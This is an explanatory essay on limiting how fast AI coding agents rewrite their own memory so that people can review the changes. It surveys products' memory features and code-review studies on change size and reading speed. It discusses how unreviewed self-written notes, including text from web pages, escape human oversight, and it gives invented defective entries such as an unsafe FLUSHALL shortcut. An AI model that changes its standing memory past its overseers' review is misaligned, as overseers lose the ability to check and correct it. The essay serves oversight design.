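# Limiting how fast an AI agent may rewrite its own memory so that people can still check the changes

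## What agents write to their own memory and what a reviewer must check

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers let the agent write notes, which software places in the model's input in later sessions. The notes can hold facts, rules and whole procedures, and in several products they take effect before any person has read them. One possible safeguard is to limit the agent to changing its notes only as fast as people can check the changes. Where to set that limit depends on how much agents write and how hard their mistakes are to see.

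A developer tells a coding agent that the project's API tests need Redis, a small database program, running on the same machine, and the agent saves this as a note. Anthropic gives nearly this sentence as an example of what its coding agent, Claude Code, will save. Three weeks later, the developer opens a new session and asks for an unrelated bug fix. The agent finds the note, starts Redis and runs the tests, which pass. Without the note, the tests would fail, and the agent might well spend the session trying to fix code that wasn't broken. If the developer had also said "skip the payment tests today, the provider's test server is down", and the agent had saved only "skip the payment tests", the later session would run just as smoothly but leave the payment code untested.

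An agent's memory store is the files or database it reads at the start of later sessions or during them. An entry is one separately readable statement, rule or procedure in the store, such as the Redis line. A persistent update is any addition, edit or deletion in the agent's memory or standing instructions that affects later sessions. Deletions count because removing the Redis line also changes what the agent does next month.

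A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour by retraining it needs data, computing time and a new round of evaluation, and nobody can read the resulting billions of weights to see what changed. Editing a memory store takes almost no effort or computing time. The edit takes effect from the next session and affects only the sessions that load that store. Anyone with access can undo it by restoring the old line. It is also in plain language, which makes human review worth considering.

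Even when a memory entry is in plain language, a reviewer can understand every word and still be wrong about what the agent will do with it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflict.

### Claude Code's auto memory

Claude Code has two kinds of memory. The first is instructions that people write in files named CLAUDE.md. Teams share the project's copy through version control, where colleagues can see each change. The agent writes the second kind, which Anthropic calls auto memory and which is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine.

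As it works, the agent saves notes about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made and approaches the user has confirmed, project deadlines and decisions, and where to find outside information such as an issue tracker. Each memory gets its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists the files. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index or the first 25 KB (a little over 4,000 words of English prose), whichever comes first. The agent opens the individual files when it needs them.

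This limit caps how much of the index a session loads. It is not a throttle, meaning a cap on how many updates, or how much changed text, may take effect in a given period, so the agent can still write at any rate. After each write to the index, Claude Code measures the file. Near the limit, it reminds the model to shorten the index by moving detail elsewhere and by merging or dropping stale entries. Over the limit, the write still succeeds, but the model receives an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session would not load anything past the cut-off. A full index therefore leads to more rewriting, of old entries as well as new ones, with no person involved.

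Anthropic describes no approval step for auto memory. The user sees a notice such as "Saved 2 memories" and can open the folder with a command to read, edit or delete what is there. Review is optional and happens after the notes are saved. Claude Code does ask for approval elsewhere. The first time a project's instruction files pull in text from outside the working directory, it shows a dialog and loads none of that text if the user declines. An audit command looks for outdated and contradictory instructions and proposes edits, but applies them only when the user asks. By default, this audit doesn't cover the auto memory folder. Auto memory also stays on one machine, so a colleague who would notice an odd change to a shared CLAUDE.md doesn't see these notes.

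The agent now saves fewer kinds of information. In June 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, code style preferences and workflow habits. By late November the agent was supposed to skip anything it could derive from the code, including architecture, file paths and debugging fixes. This probably reduces the number of notes that go out of date as the code changes. But the remaining notes are largely preferences, corrections and decisions, which a reviewer cannot confirm by checking the code. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes the opposite choice. Copilot's agents store facts about a single repository, such as coding conventions and dependencies between files, and the system checks each memory against the current code before applying it.

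### Dreams

As an agent adds notes one at a time over many sessions, its memory store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. The guide to Anthropic's *Dreams* proposes fixing this through consolidation, a pass in which a model merges, corrects and prunes many entries at once. *Dreams* is a research preview for developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform.

A developer submits one existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, chooses a model, and may add general guidance, such as a request to focus on coding style. The system copies the input store. The model then reads the store and the transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights from the sessions. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. The result is a separate store, which the developer can inspect and attach to future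 sessions or discard.

This arrangement is much better for a reviewer than auto memory, because the old store stays intact, the new one has no effect until someone attaches it, and the developer can compare the two. The transcript of the dream also remains available. But the change arrives as an entire store, with material from as many as 100 sessions added, and the obvious choice is to accept or reject all of it. Asking for another dream is a poor way to fix one bad line, because the pipeline synthesises rather than edits, and Anthropic warns that instructions aimed at particular sentences generally have no effect. The developer has to correct individual memories through a separate interface.

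Anthropic tells developers to review the output, but a program can attach the new store without approval as soon as the job finishes. The guide's sample code gets the finished store and opens a session with it in the next statement.

The API reference for Anthropic's *Dreams*, as it stood in early December 2026, includes a newer option called `update_existing`, which makes a dream write its result into the input store. The guide still states that a dream never modifies its input. Writing to a new store remains the default. With the option on, there is no second store to hold back or compare. If the dream fails or someone cancels it, the store keeps whatever the dream had written by then, so an agent may go on working from a half-reorganised memory. Anthropic requires write permission for this option and refuses to run two such dreams on the same store at once. Those rules prevent collisions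 between programs but don't give anyone a chance to reject the changes.

### Codex memories

OpenAI announced memory for its coding agent, Codex, in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Memory is off by default according to OpenAI's *Memories*, and OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, still tells users to turn it on with a setting.

Codex writes its memories later, in the background. To avoid summarising unfinished work, it waits until a conversation has been idle for a set time, which is six hours by default according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. The process then starts when the user next opens a session. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the developers' notes in the Codex repository, describes two phases, extraction and consolidation.

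During extraction, a model reads each eligible conversation separately and produces a detailed "raw memory" and a short summary. The software removes secrets such as passwords from this output. Consolidation works on many raw memories at once, which the software selects by how often and how recently Codex has used them. The software also compares the memory folder with its state after the last successful run. If nothing has changed, it stops. Otherwise, it writes the differences to a file and starts another agent, which reads that file and updates the lasting memory.

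OpenAI says this second agent runs "with no approvals, no network, and local write access only". Cutting off the network limits what the agent can do while it consolidates, but doesn't stop a later session with network access from reading and following a bad line. The file of differences is close to what a human reviewer would ask for, at least on the input side, but Codex prepares it for the model and deletes it once the agent has finished, so that deleted content does not stay on disk. That is a sensible privacy measure, but a user who later opens the folder finds the new text without a list of what changed.

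OpenAI calls these files "generated state". Users may inspect them, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand-editing as the main way to control them. It recommends keeping any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that people maintain, or in other documentation. Users can also bar a particular conversation from feeding the memory, so they have some control over its sources, but they have no say over its contents before they are written. By default, the sources include conversations in which the agent searched the web or called outside tools, so text written by strangers can end up in the memory. OpenAI provides a setting that excludes these conversations. In August 2026, MacStories described another source, Computer History, which records interaction events on a Mac rather than conversations and has Codex turn them into memory files.

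### How large and how frequent the changes are

The vendors' documentation for these products gives maximums but no observed rates. By default, Codex considers up to 16 past conversations each time it starts, keeps up to 256 recent raw memories for consolidation, and ignores conversations more than 30 days old. The settings allow up to 128 conversations and 4,096 raw memories. OpenAI presents the startup limits as a way to bound the machine's work per start. Someone who opened Codex once a day with a full backlog could get 16 new raw memories a day, plus a revised set of consolidated files. Raising the conversation limit to its maximum would increase that to 128 raw memories a day, whether or not a person could review them all.

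Public code repositories give a better view of real changes because they preserve the history of context files, the instructions that agents read before they start work, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, traced the edit histories of 2,303 such files in 1,925 repositories. The files were actively maintained, with substantive edits to the instructions, whereas ordinary documentation tends to change little. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes the pattern as frequent small additions, similar to the way configuration code grows.

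*Agent READMEs* reproduces an edit that adds the line "Write tests for every change". The line is only five words long, but it applies to every later task in the repository. Change size, meaning how much altered material a reviewer gets in one piece, predicts reading time fairly well but predicts the consequences of a memory entry poorly. A throttle that counted only lines would therefore allow this edit.

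The files also tend to grow. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) counted how often people added and deleted section headings. People added headings about tools and agent configuration 383 times and deleted them 149 times, so 72% of these changes were additions. The count leaves out edits beneath unchanged headings, so the total number of edits must be higher. If agents' own stores grow in the same way, each new entry has to be consistent with more old ones.

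The same study found that a single author dominates most files. The top author's mean ownership share was 96% for AGENTS.md files, 91% for CLAUDE.md files and 89% for Copilot's instruction files. The figures don't show whether someone else approved the edits, but they suggest that in a typical project one person knows why each line is there and that any other reviewer lacks that context.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to notes that agents write for themselves. A person who edits a context file has usually decided that the edit is worth the trouble. An agent that saves notes as a by-product of each session makes no such decision, so the rates in repositories are probably lower than the rates for agents' own notes. It is also unclear how much would be lost by slowing agents' edits. *Agent Skill Evolution* summarises work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that context files do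 not generally raise success on tasks and add over 20% to the cost of running the model. If the same is true of self-written notes, holding some of them back for a few days as a precaution would do little harm.

### How an update can be defective

An update is defective if it is false, too broad, outdated, unsafe or harmful to behaviour that worked before. The Redis note can illustrate the main kinds. Suppose the developer said in one session that the API tests need a local Redis instance, that Redis has to use port 6380 on this laptop, and that the agent should skip the payment tests today. All the entries in the table are invented.

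| Kind of defect | Entry in the store | What is wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | "API tests require a local PostgreSQL instance." | The agent misread an error message | The source session, or a test run |
| One-off exception turned into a rule | "Skip the payment tests." | The developer meant that day only | The source session |
| Lost qualifier | "Redis runs on port 6380." | True on one laptop | The source session, or a test on another machine |
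| Stale fact | "API tests require a local Redis instance." | The team has since replaced Redis | A check against the current code |
| Unsafe shortcut | "If old data breaks the tests, run FLUSHALL." | The command wipes every database on the Redis server, which other people may share | The text, for a reader who knows the command |
| Conflict with another entry | "Start Redis before running tests." | Another entry reads "Never start services without asking." | The text of the whole store |

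A careful reviewer can find only the unsafe shortcut and the conflict by reading the text. The reviewer needs some experience with Redis to recognise the shortcut, and needs to see the existing entries as well as the new line to recognise the conflict. In a store of 200 entries, a new entry could conflict with any of the 200, and after a consolidation that may have changed every entry, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs to compare. Nobody will check that many by eye, so conflicts are well suited to an admission test, an automatic check that a proposed update must pass before it persists. Conflicts are also hard to notice from the agent's behaviour. Anthropic warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so the agent can behave well one day and badly the next with the same store.

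The one-off exception and the lost qualifier are harder to check. "Skip the payment tests" is clear, specific and plausible, and the wording doesn't show that "today" is missing. The reviewer has to go back to the session, which may no longer exist. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period, but not memory files. The event files behind Computer History last 48 hours, according to OpenAI's account in MacStories, while the memory files stay on the machine. Because an entry can outlast the evidence for it, the retention period affects how long a batch of updates can safely wait for review.

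Consolidation can cause this kind of damage even when every input was correct. For example, a store might hold one note that Redis uses port 6379 on the build server and a later note that it uses 6380 on the laptop. If either note has already lost its location, the two look like a contradiction, and a model that replaces contradicted entries with the latest value will delete a true statement. A reviewer who reads only the new store sees the line about port 6380 and can't tell that anything was deleted. The reviewer needs the old store to notice the deletion and the sessions to judge whether it was right.

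Stale facts are a different problem, because the entry was correct when the agent wrote it. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. Treude and Baltes named the same process in context files "context rot". *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) uses their term when it examines whether claims about a program's architecture match its code. It cites an earlier survey that found architecture sections in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files, so many of these files describe something that keeps changing. Reviewing an entry when it is written cannot catch an error that develops later, and limiting new updates doesn't help either. A person or a program has to recheck old entries, as GitHub's automatic check does before an entry is used. Claude Code adds a time stamp to its memory files, which shows how old a note is but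 not whether it is still true.

A reviewer can't catch every harmful entry by reading it. Experiments with self-revising agents have found that a sensible-looking rule can spoil behaviour that worked before. Only a behavioural test will show this, and a short test may mislead. McMillan's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that agents follow their instruction files less well as a session goes on, so an entry that takes full effect in the first ten minutes of a test may have much less effect in the third hour of real work.

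### What counts as meaningful oversight

Oversight of an agent's memory is meaningful if a reviewer catches a stated share of defective updates before they take effect and can reject them. Auto memory and Codex memories fail the timing condition because their updates take effect whether or not anyone reads them. A dream that writes to a new store meets the timing and rejection conditions if someone reviews the store before attaching it. The share of defects a reviewer would catch is unknown for all three products.

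That share depends on the detection probability, the chance that a reviewer notices a defect that is present. An organisation can estimate it by planting known bad entries among real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Approval rates can't replace this test, because a reviewer who accepts 98% of updates may be seeing excellent updates or may have stopped reading them.

The arithmetic is short. If an agent makes *N* updates a day, a fraction *q* of them are defective, and the reviewer catches a share *p* of the defective ones, then

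*defective updates that get through per day* = *N* × *q* × (1 − *p*).

If an agent makes 40 updates a day, 5% of them defective, and a reviewer catches 80% of the defects, 0.4 bad entries get through each day, or two in a five-day week. If the volume doubles to 80 and the reviewer, reading faster, catches only half the defects, two bad entries get through each day, or ten a week, which is five times as many. These inputs are made up, but the example shows why it is wrong to assume that *p* is fixed. Detection may fall with change size, with the review rate (how much material the reviewer checks per hour), and with reviewer load (how much one person has to check in a sitting, a day or a week).

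The effect of the agent's writing speed on review also differs by kind of defect. A reviewer without the transcript will miss most of the qualifiers the agent dropped, at any speed, and an average over all kinds of defect would hide this. Slowing the agent down helps only with mistakes that a person could find given more time and the right material.

An organisation therefore needs to know how many updates, and how large, one person can check in a day before the detection probability drops below the level it has promised. A throttle makes sense only if *p* rises when *N* falls.

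## Records of real reviews: change size and reading speed

Programmers have a rule of thumb that one reviewer should check no more than 200 to 400 changed lines at a time, no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The rule comes largely from a single study of working programmers, and its main measure can fall even when reviewers are as alert as ever. The rule would have to be sound, and apply to prose, for us to set a throttle mostly by converting lines into memory entries.

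### The Cisco study

Smart Bear Software, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator, ran the study with the Cisco team that made MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection, contains the seller's own summary. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every code change before it entered the shared codebase, producing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. The tool showed the old and new code side by side and logged the lines, person-hours and defects. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, stressed in an interview with Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and not an academic exercise. The use of production code is a strength, but the company had an obvious interest in the result and cites the study on a page that promotes the tool.

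Smart Bear measured a review's effectiveness by its defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density dropped steeply once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the company concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density also fell as reviewers read faster. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's sceptical reading of the full chapter, quotes the findings that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, and that above 450 lines an hour the density was below average in 87% of cases.

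The time limit follows partly from the other two limits. If nobody should read more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should read for more than an hour. AgileConnection presents the time limit's agreement with general knowledge about concentration as support for the whole study. According to Conley, the full chapter reports a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour, so the limit doesn't rest only on arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation.

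The defect counts come from only 300 of the study's reviews, drawn at random. Smart Bear didn't consider the tool's defect log reliable enough, so its analysts read the discussions in those reviews and counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none. Nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so it's unclear whether those reviewers missed defects or had none to find, and the study can't be used to estimate a detection probability.

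The Cisco team also did not generally work within the limits drawn from its records. Its 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, a mean of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes may account for much of that mean.

In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added comments to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found far fewer defects in these, never more than 30 per thousand lines. Smart Bear considered two explanations, that authors caught their own mistakes while writing the comments or that the comments lulled reviewers into checking only what the author had pointed out. After examining 300 such reviews, it favoured the first, since reviewers often argued with the comments or raised problems elsewhere. Conley suspects the second and notes that the study doesn't report how often reviewers found defects in the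 lines that the author had annotated. The same question applies to memory updates, because an agent can attach a fluent justification to every entry with almost no effort. If reviewers then rejected fewer entries, it could be because the entries had improved or because reviewers were checking them less carefully.

### How density can fall while attention stays the same

The same chapter reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 an hour, whatever their size. Suppose every reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and spends one hour on each change. A 200-line change then has a density of 75 defects per thousand lines, and a 600-line change has a density of 25. On a chart, large changes would seem to overwhelm reviewers, even though the reviewers were equally alert in both cases.

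The share of defects caught also falls, but this time because the reviewer has less time for each line. The table assumes the code really contains 100 defects per thousand lines.

| Review | Time per line | Defects caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines in one hour | 18 seconds | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| 600 lines in one hour | 6 seconds | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| 600 lines as three changes, 20 minutes each | 6 seconds | 15 of 60 | 25% |
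| 600 lines in three hours | 18 seconds | 45 of 60 | 75% |

Splitting the 600 lines into three changes doesn't help here, because the reviewer still has only an hour for all of them. If reviewers work this way, the organisation would need to cap the total number of entries per hour of reviewing time rather than the size of each change, or add reviewing time. An agent limited to 10 entries per update could still submit 12 updates a day, and a reviewer with half an hour a day would have 15 seconds for each entry. If long changes tire reviewers or make them lose track of what they have read, splitting would help even with the total time unchanged.

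It's uncertain how much of the Cisco result this explains. Smart Bear called the hourly rate constant, but "94% found fewer than 20" gives only an upper limit, and reviews that found nothing also fall below it. Conley also reports that the study found no clear relation between reading speed and the amount of code. If so, reviewers tended to spend longer on larger changes, contrary to the assumption of a fixed hour.

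Small changes also produce extreme defect densities simply because they have few lines. One defect in a 20-line change gives 50 per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line change would need 50 defects to match it. Small changes will therefore produce the highest points on any such chart, along with many zeros, even if reviewers catch the same share of defects at every size. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, raised a similar objection to an earlier study of code inspections, which "used the size variable on both sides of the equation". The Cisco chart of density against reading speed has the same problem, since both quantities are calculated from the number of lines.

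The advice is still reasonable, since a team that spends an hour on 200 lines will almost certainly catch a larger share of the defects than a team that spends an hour on 2,000. But the bend in the chart at 200 lines is poor evidence that reviewers' attention runs out at that size, so the number shouldn't be used to set a throttle. The chapter's least known recommendation, to spend at least five minutes on any change, even a single line, may carry over better. That seems about right for a one-line rule that will affect every later session.

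### Reading speed and the share of defects caught

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, avoided the density problem by measuring the share of defects that a review removed. They could estimate what each review missed because their data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record their time and their defects at every step, including defects found later in compiling and testing.

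The study analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, using regression models and mixed models, which allow for lasting differences between individuals. Reading speed still made a significant difference after the analysis accounted for developer ability and other features of the process. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

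This is better evidence for a throttle than the Cisco study, because the outcome is close to the detection probability *p* and the controls rule out some other explanations. Discouragingly, reviewers still missed a good part of the defects at two hundred lines an hour, which is less than half the speed that Smart Bear allows. The true share caught must be somewhat lower than the measured share, because the total includes only the defects that somebody eventually found.

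The developers in this study were reviewing their own programs. They knew what each line was for, which helps, but they were also likely to repeat the misunderstanding that had caused the error. A person reviewing an agent's notes doesn't share the agent's misreading, but also doesn't know what happened in the session unless they took part in it. It's hard to say which reviewer would do better at a given speed.

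Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), covered much of the same ground using classroom and project data. Paulk found that program size, programmer ability and disciplined working methods all affected quality, while years of experience did not. Paulk also warned that teams may hold every required review and still read faster than the recommended rate. An organisation that caps an agent's updates could easily end up in the same position, with a log of completed reviews but no record of how long reviewers spent reading.

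### Inspections of documents

Memory entries are prose, so reviewing changes to them is more like inspecting specifications and design documents than reviewing code. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, the book that contains the Cisco chapter, the procedure that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s covered up to 250 lines "of prose or source code".

NASA used inspections from the early 1990s to recommend ranges for the number of inspectors, the length of the meeting and the page rate (pages covered per hour of meeting). Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested these ranges on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres. The inspections covered requirements, designs, code, test plans and other material.

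Only 627 of the records allowed a comparison by page rate. Inspections within the recommended range found 13.8 defects on average, and the others found 6.5. This apparent support for slow reading comes entirely from projects before 1995, when the averages were 15.6 and 7.4. From 1995 on they were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to the range, so the newer comparison is weak, but it does not show the twofold advantage found in the older data.

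A year before the newer result, the researchers had found a benefit in recent projects as well. They then discovered that some centres had recorded the combined hours of all participants as the length of the meeting. When they corrected the error, the page rates changed and the significant difference disappeared. A cap on the review rate for memory entries would depend on the same kind of time record, which would be distorted just as badly if a reviewer left a browser tab open during lunch.

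Another result is more useful for judging the drawbacks of a throttle. Inspections that kept to the page rate, which meant reading more slowly, found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. The two-hour limit on meetings showed the reverse, since longer meetings found more defects in total and per page but fewer per hour. Shull and Seaman doubted that any single set of limits could maximize both the number of defects found and the number found per hour. The right speed for reviewing memory entries therefore depends on how much harm a bad entry can do, and the most efficient speed may be too fast for dangerous ones.

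Their memo is a limited guide to prose because it pools pages of requirements with pages of code. It also counts inspections as non-compliant if they fall above or below a recommended range, so some of these may have been too slow rather than too fast. The memo doesn't restate the ranges, so it gives no pages-per-hour figure to copy.

Laitenberger and colleagues separated documents from code in their analysis of 340 reviews at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg. Of these, 145 were reviews of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code. The median specification was 24 pages long and the median design 22.5. Most reviews had three reviewers, usually experts on the material, who prepared individually and then met to record the defects.

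The researchers wanted to know whether longer documents produce more defects because there is more to find, or because people spend more time on them. They used path analysis, which fits regressions to a diagram of assumed causes. In the diagram, size affects the number of defects found both directly and through preparation effort, the total hours that reviewers spend reading before the meeting. Because they expected diminishing returns, they fitted curves of the form

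*A* = *α* × *B*^*β*, with *β* between 0 and 1,

by taking logarithms of both sides. The table gives standardised coefficients, so 0.77 means that a rise of one standard deviation in preparation goes with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in defects found.

| Material | Size on preparation | Preparation on defects found | Size on defects found, directly | Size on defects found, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
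| Specifications | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Designs | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Code | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The last column is the sum of the direct effect and the effect through preparation. For specifications, this is 0.17 × 0.77 + 0.11 = 0.24. Preparation mattered about three times as much as size for specifications, twice as much for code and only slightly more for designs.

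The 0.17 is the most interesting number for memory review. The length of a specification had little to do with how long people prepared, so longer specifications probably got fewer minutes per page. This is close to the fixed hour in the Cisco arithmetic, but here the material is prose. Preparation time per reviewer alone accounted for 49% of the variation in defects found in specifications, 42% in designs and 29% in code. If anything, reading time seems to matter more for documents than for programs.

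Causation may run from defects to preparation time, because a reviewer who keeps finding problems will take longer. The model also predicts the number of defects found rather than the share caught, and a badly written specification has more defects to find. All the relationships flattened out at higher values, so doubling the preparation would not have doubled the defects found. Laitenberger and colleagues acknowledged that much of the variation remained unexplained.

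The figures still give an idea of how much time serious document review takes. The median specification review took 7 person-hours, including the meeting. Spread over 24 pages, that is roughly 17 person-minutes a page, and specification reviews found about one defect for every two pages. Glancing at a "Saved 2 memories" notice isn't comparable. But the specification reviewers had a whole document that stated its purpose, while a note such as "Skip the payment tests" comes without the conversation that would expose the mistake. A limit based on pages per hour would allow time to read the entry but not to find that conversation.

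### Changes spread over many files

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that the rate of useful comments at Microsoft falls as the number of files in a review rises, though the decline is noticeable only at 20 files or more. This is much gentler than a steep drop after 200 lines, but the two measures differ. Here the author of the change judges which comments were useful, and only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives no sample size for the file result, so the 20-file threshold deserves only modest weight.

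Its figures on familiarity may be more relevant to memory. When reviewers were new to a part of the codebase, authors judged 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. If something similar holds for memory stores, rotating reviewers to spread the load will lead to more missed errors, and a limit that suits the regular reviewer will be too high for a substitute.

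Defects that cause real harm are a better test than comments. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, used the case-control design from medicine, which starts with two groups that had different outcomes and looks back for what set them apart. In the records of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, they identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved code that contained one.

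The number of directories in a change was the strongest predictor. Each additional directory multiplied the odds that reviewers would catch the defect by 0.76. The numbers of files and changed lines were so closely correlated with the number of directories that the researchers kept only one of the three in their model. The result could reflect scattered changes, long changes or both, so it doesn't show which of these a throttle should limit.

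Reviewers caught more defects in longer reviews, though the estimated effect per unit of time was small. Review time in this study runs from the start of a review until someone merges or abandons the change. It includes nights, weekends and waiting for a reply, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that the reason may be fatigue or haste, or that security may take skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. This is at best suggestive evidence about reviewer load, because the variable counts reviews over a whole career rather than in a day or a week.

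Whether reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its kind. They caught all 53 defects that involved a function known to be dangerous, but only 9 of the 81 that involved poor checking of user input. Paul and colleagues attribute this to how much context a reviewer needs, since a few lines are enough to recognise a dangerous function, while other defects require understanding much more of the program or running it. The unsafe command and the missing "today" in the Redis example differ in much the same way.

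These proportions don't measure how likely reviewers are to catch a defect, because the researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "overflow", "race" and "strcpy", and the missed ones in a bug tracker. So 516 out of 890 doesn't mean that Chromium OS reviewers catch 58% of security defects. Some of the contrast between categories may also come from the two ways of searching.

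The largest and most recent of these studies, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. A pull request is a bundle of proposed changes that others review before a project adopts them. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and the researchers asked whether files further down the list cause more trouble later. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file.

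By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The trend is statistically significant because there is so much data, but position explains well under 1% of the variation. The measure is also crude, because it counts more than half of all files as buggy. Many of these "bugs" must be ordinary maintenance or problems that no reviewer could have seen. Alphabetical position is also a poor guide to reading order, since 57.6% of reviewers in the same researchers' earlier survey said that they navigate in some other way.

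The hidden-bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. That is plausible, and it would be a reason not to split a consolidation into single entries. But a two-file change may be a quick repair to code that keeps breaking, and the study didn't control for how complex the files were or how often people changed them. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

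They also found that each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that compounds, the odds for a file in a 20-file pull request are about a fifth of those in a 2-file one. The Cisco problem applies here too, because a reviewer who writes five comments on every pull request, whatever its size, will comment on a smaller share of the files when there are more of them. The drop therefore doesn't show that the files without comments got less attention. Files that received comments were slightly more likely to have a hidden bug afterwards, probably because reviewers comment on code that was already difficult.

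### Defects after release

A 2016 analysis by McIntosh and colleagues seemed to find that hurried reviews let defects into released versions of Qt, a large toolkit for building applications. Its count of "rushed" reviews, those that went faster than 200 lines an hour, was among the strongest predictors of defects after the release of Qt 5.1.

In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and extended it to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. In the original model for Qt 5.1, rushed reviews had a chi-square value of 48, a measure of how much a variable contributes to the model. In the repeat, the value was 3, which is not statistically significant. For Chrome, rushed reviews were significant in three of the six releases.

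Removing every review measure from the models hardly made them worse. The share of variation that the model explained fell from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. For Chrome, the largest drop was two percentage points. The strongest predictors were a component's number of earlier defects, its size and who had worked on it. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

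The researchers traced the instability to the choice of variables. Rushed reviews, undiscussed changes, busy components and earlier defects tend to occur together, so an analyst has to drop some of them before fitting the model. That choice can determine whether reading speed appears to matter. The researchers then tried Bayesian networks, which map how all the variables depend on one another instead of treating each as a separate cause. In the network for the combined data, no review measure was directly linked to later defects, although some were indirectly linked.

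This failure to confirm the earlier finding should lower confidence in any claim that a particular reading speed leads to fewer defects in use. Careful reading may still help, though. A defect is counted only if it gets past testing as well as review and users report it, and the analysis adds up defects for whole directories, so it could easily miss the effect of one reviewer's haste. Kemerer and Paulk measured something much closer to the review itself and found that speed did matter.

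### What goes along with size

Krutauz and colleagues found that in Chrome 39, 18.3% of directories with fewer than 10 reviews had a defect after release, compared with 69.8% of directories with 36 or more reviews. Busy code tends to have more changes, more reviews and more defects, so this difference is not a reason for Google to review less.

Change size has the same problem. Renaming a function across 60 files makes a large change that a reviewer can check almost mechanically, while a one-line change to a permission check may take an afternoon to understand. Developers split up work that is easy to split, so the changes that stay large may be new features that make sense only as a whole, or rush jobs before a deadline. Teams also send different changes to different reviewers. Statistical controls can remove recorded differences, but a repository rarely records how difficult a change was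 or how long anyone looked at it.

Records like these still show what reviewers do when nobody is experimenting on them. Reviewers often ignore the recommended limits, and at Lucent they didn't spend much more time on long specifications than on short ones. The records also support a limit on material per hour better than a limit on the size of each update. Reviewers who spent more time on the same amount of material tended to find more defects in the developers' own reviews, at Lucent, and in NASA's older projects, though not in its newer ones. The evidence that size does harm by itself when reviewers have enough time is much weaker. At Lucent, the direct effect of size on the number of defects found in code wasn't significant.

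An organisation that keeps a log of memory reviews will run into the same difficulty. Its large updates will mostly be consolidations, and its small ones will be single notes from recent sessions. If reviewers reject 6% of the entries in the small updates and 2% in the large ones, they may be skimming the large ones, or consolidation may have already removed the worst entries. Another year of logs wouldn't settle which explanation is right. The organisation would have to randomly assign reviewers to see similar entries in either small or large sets, as researchers have done with code.

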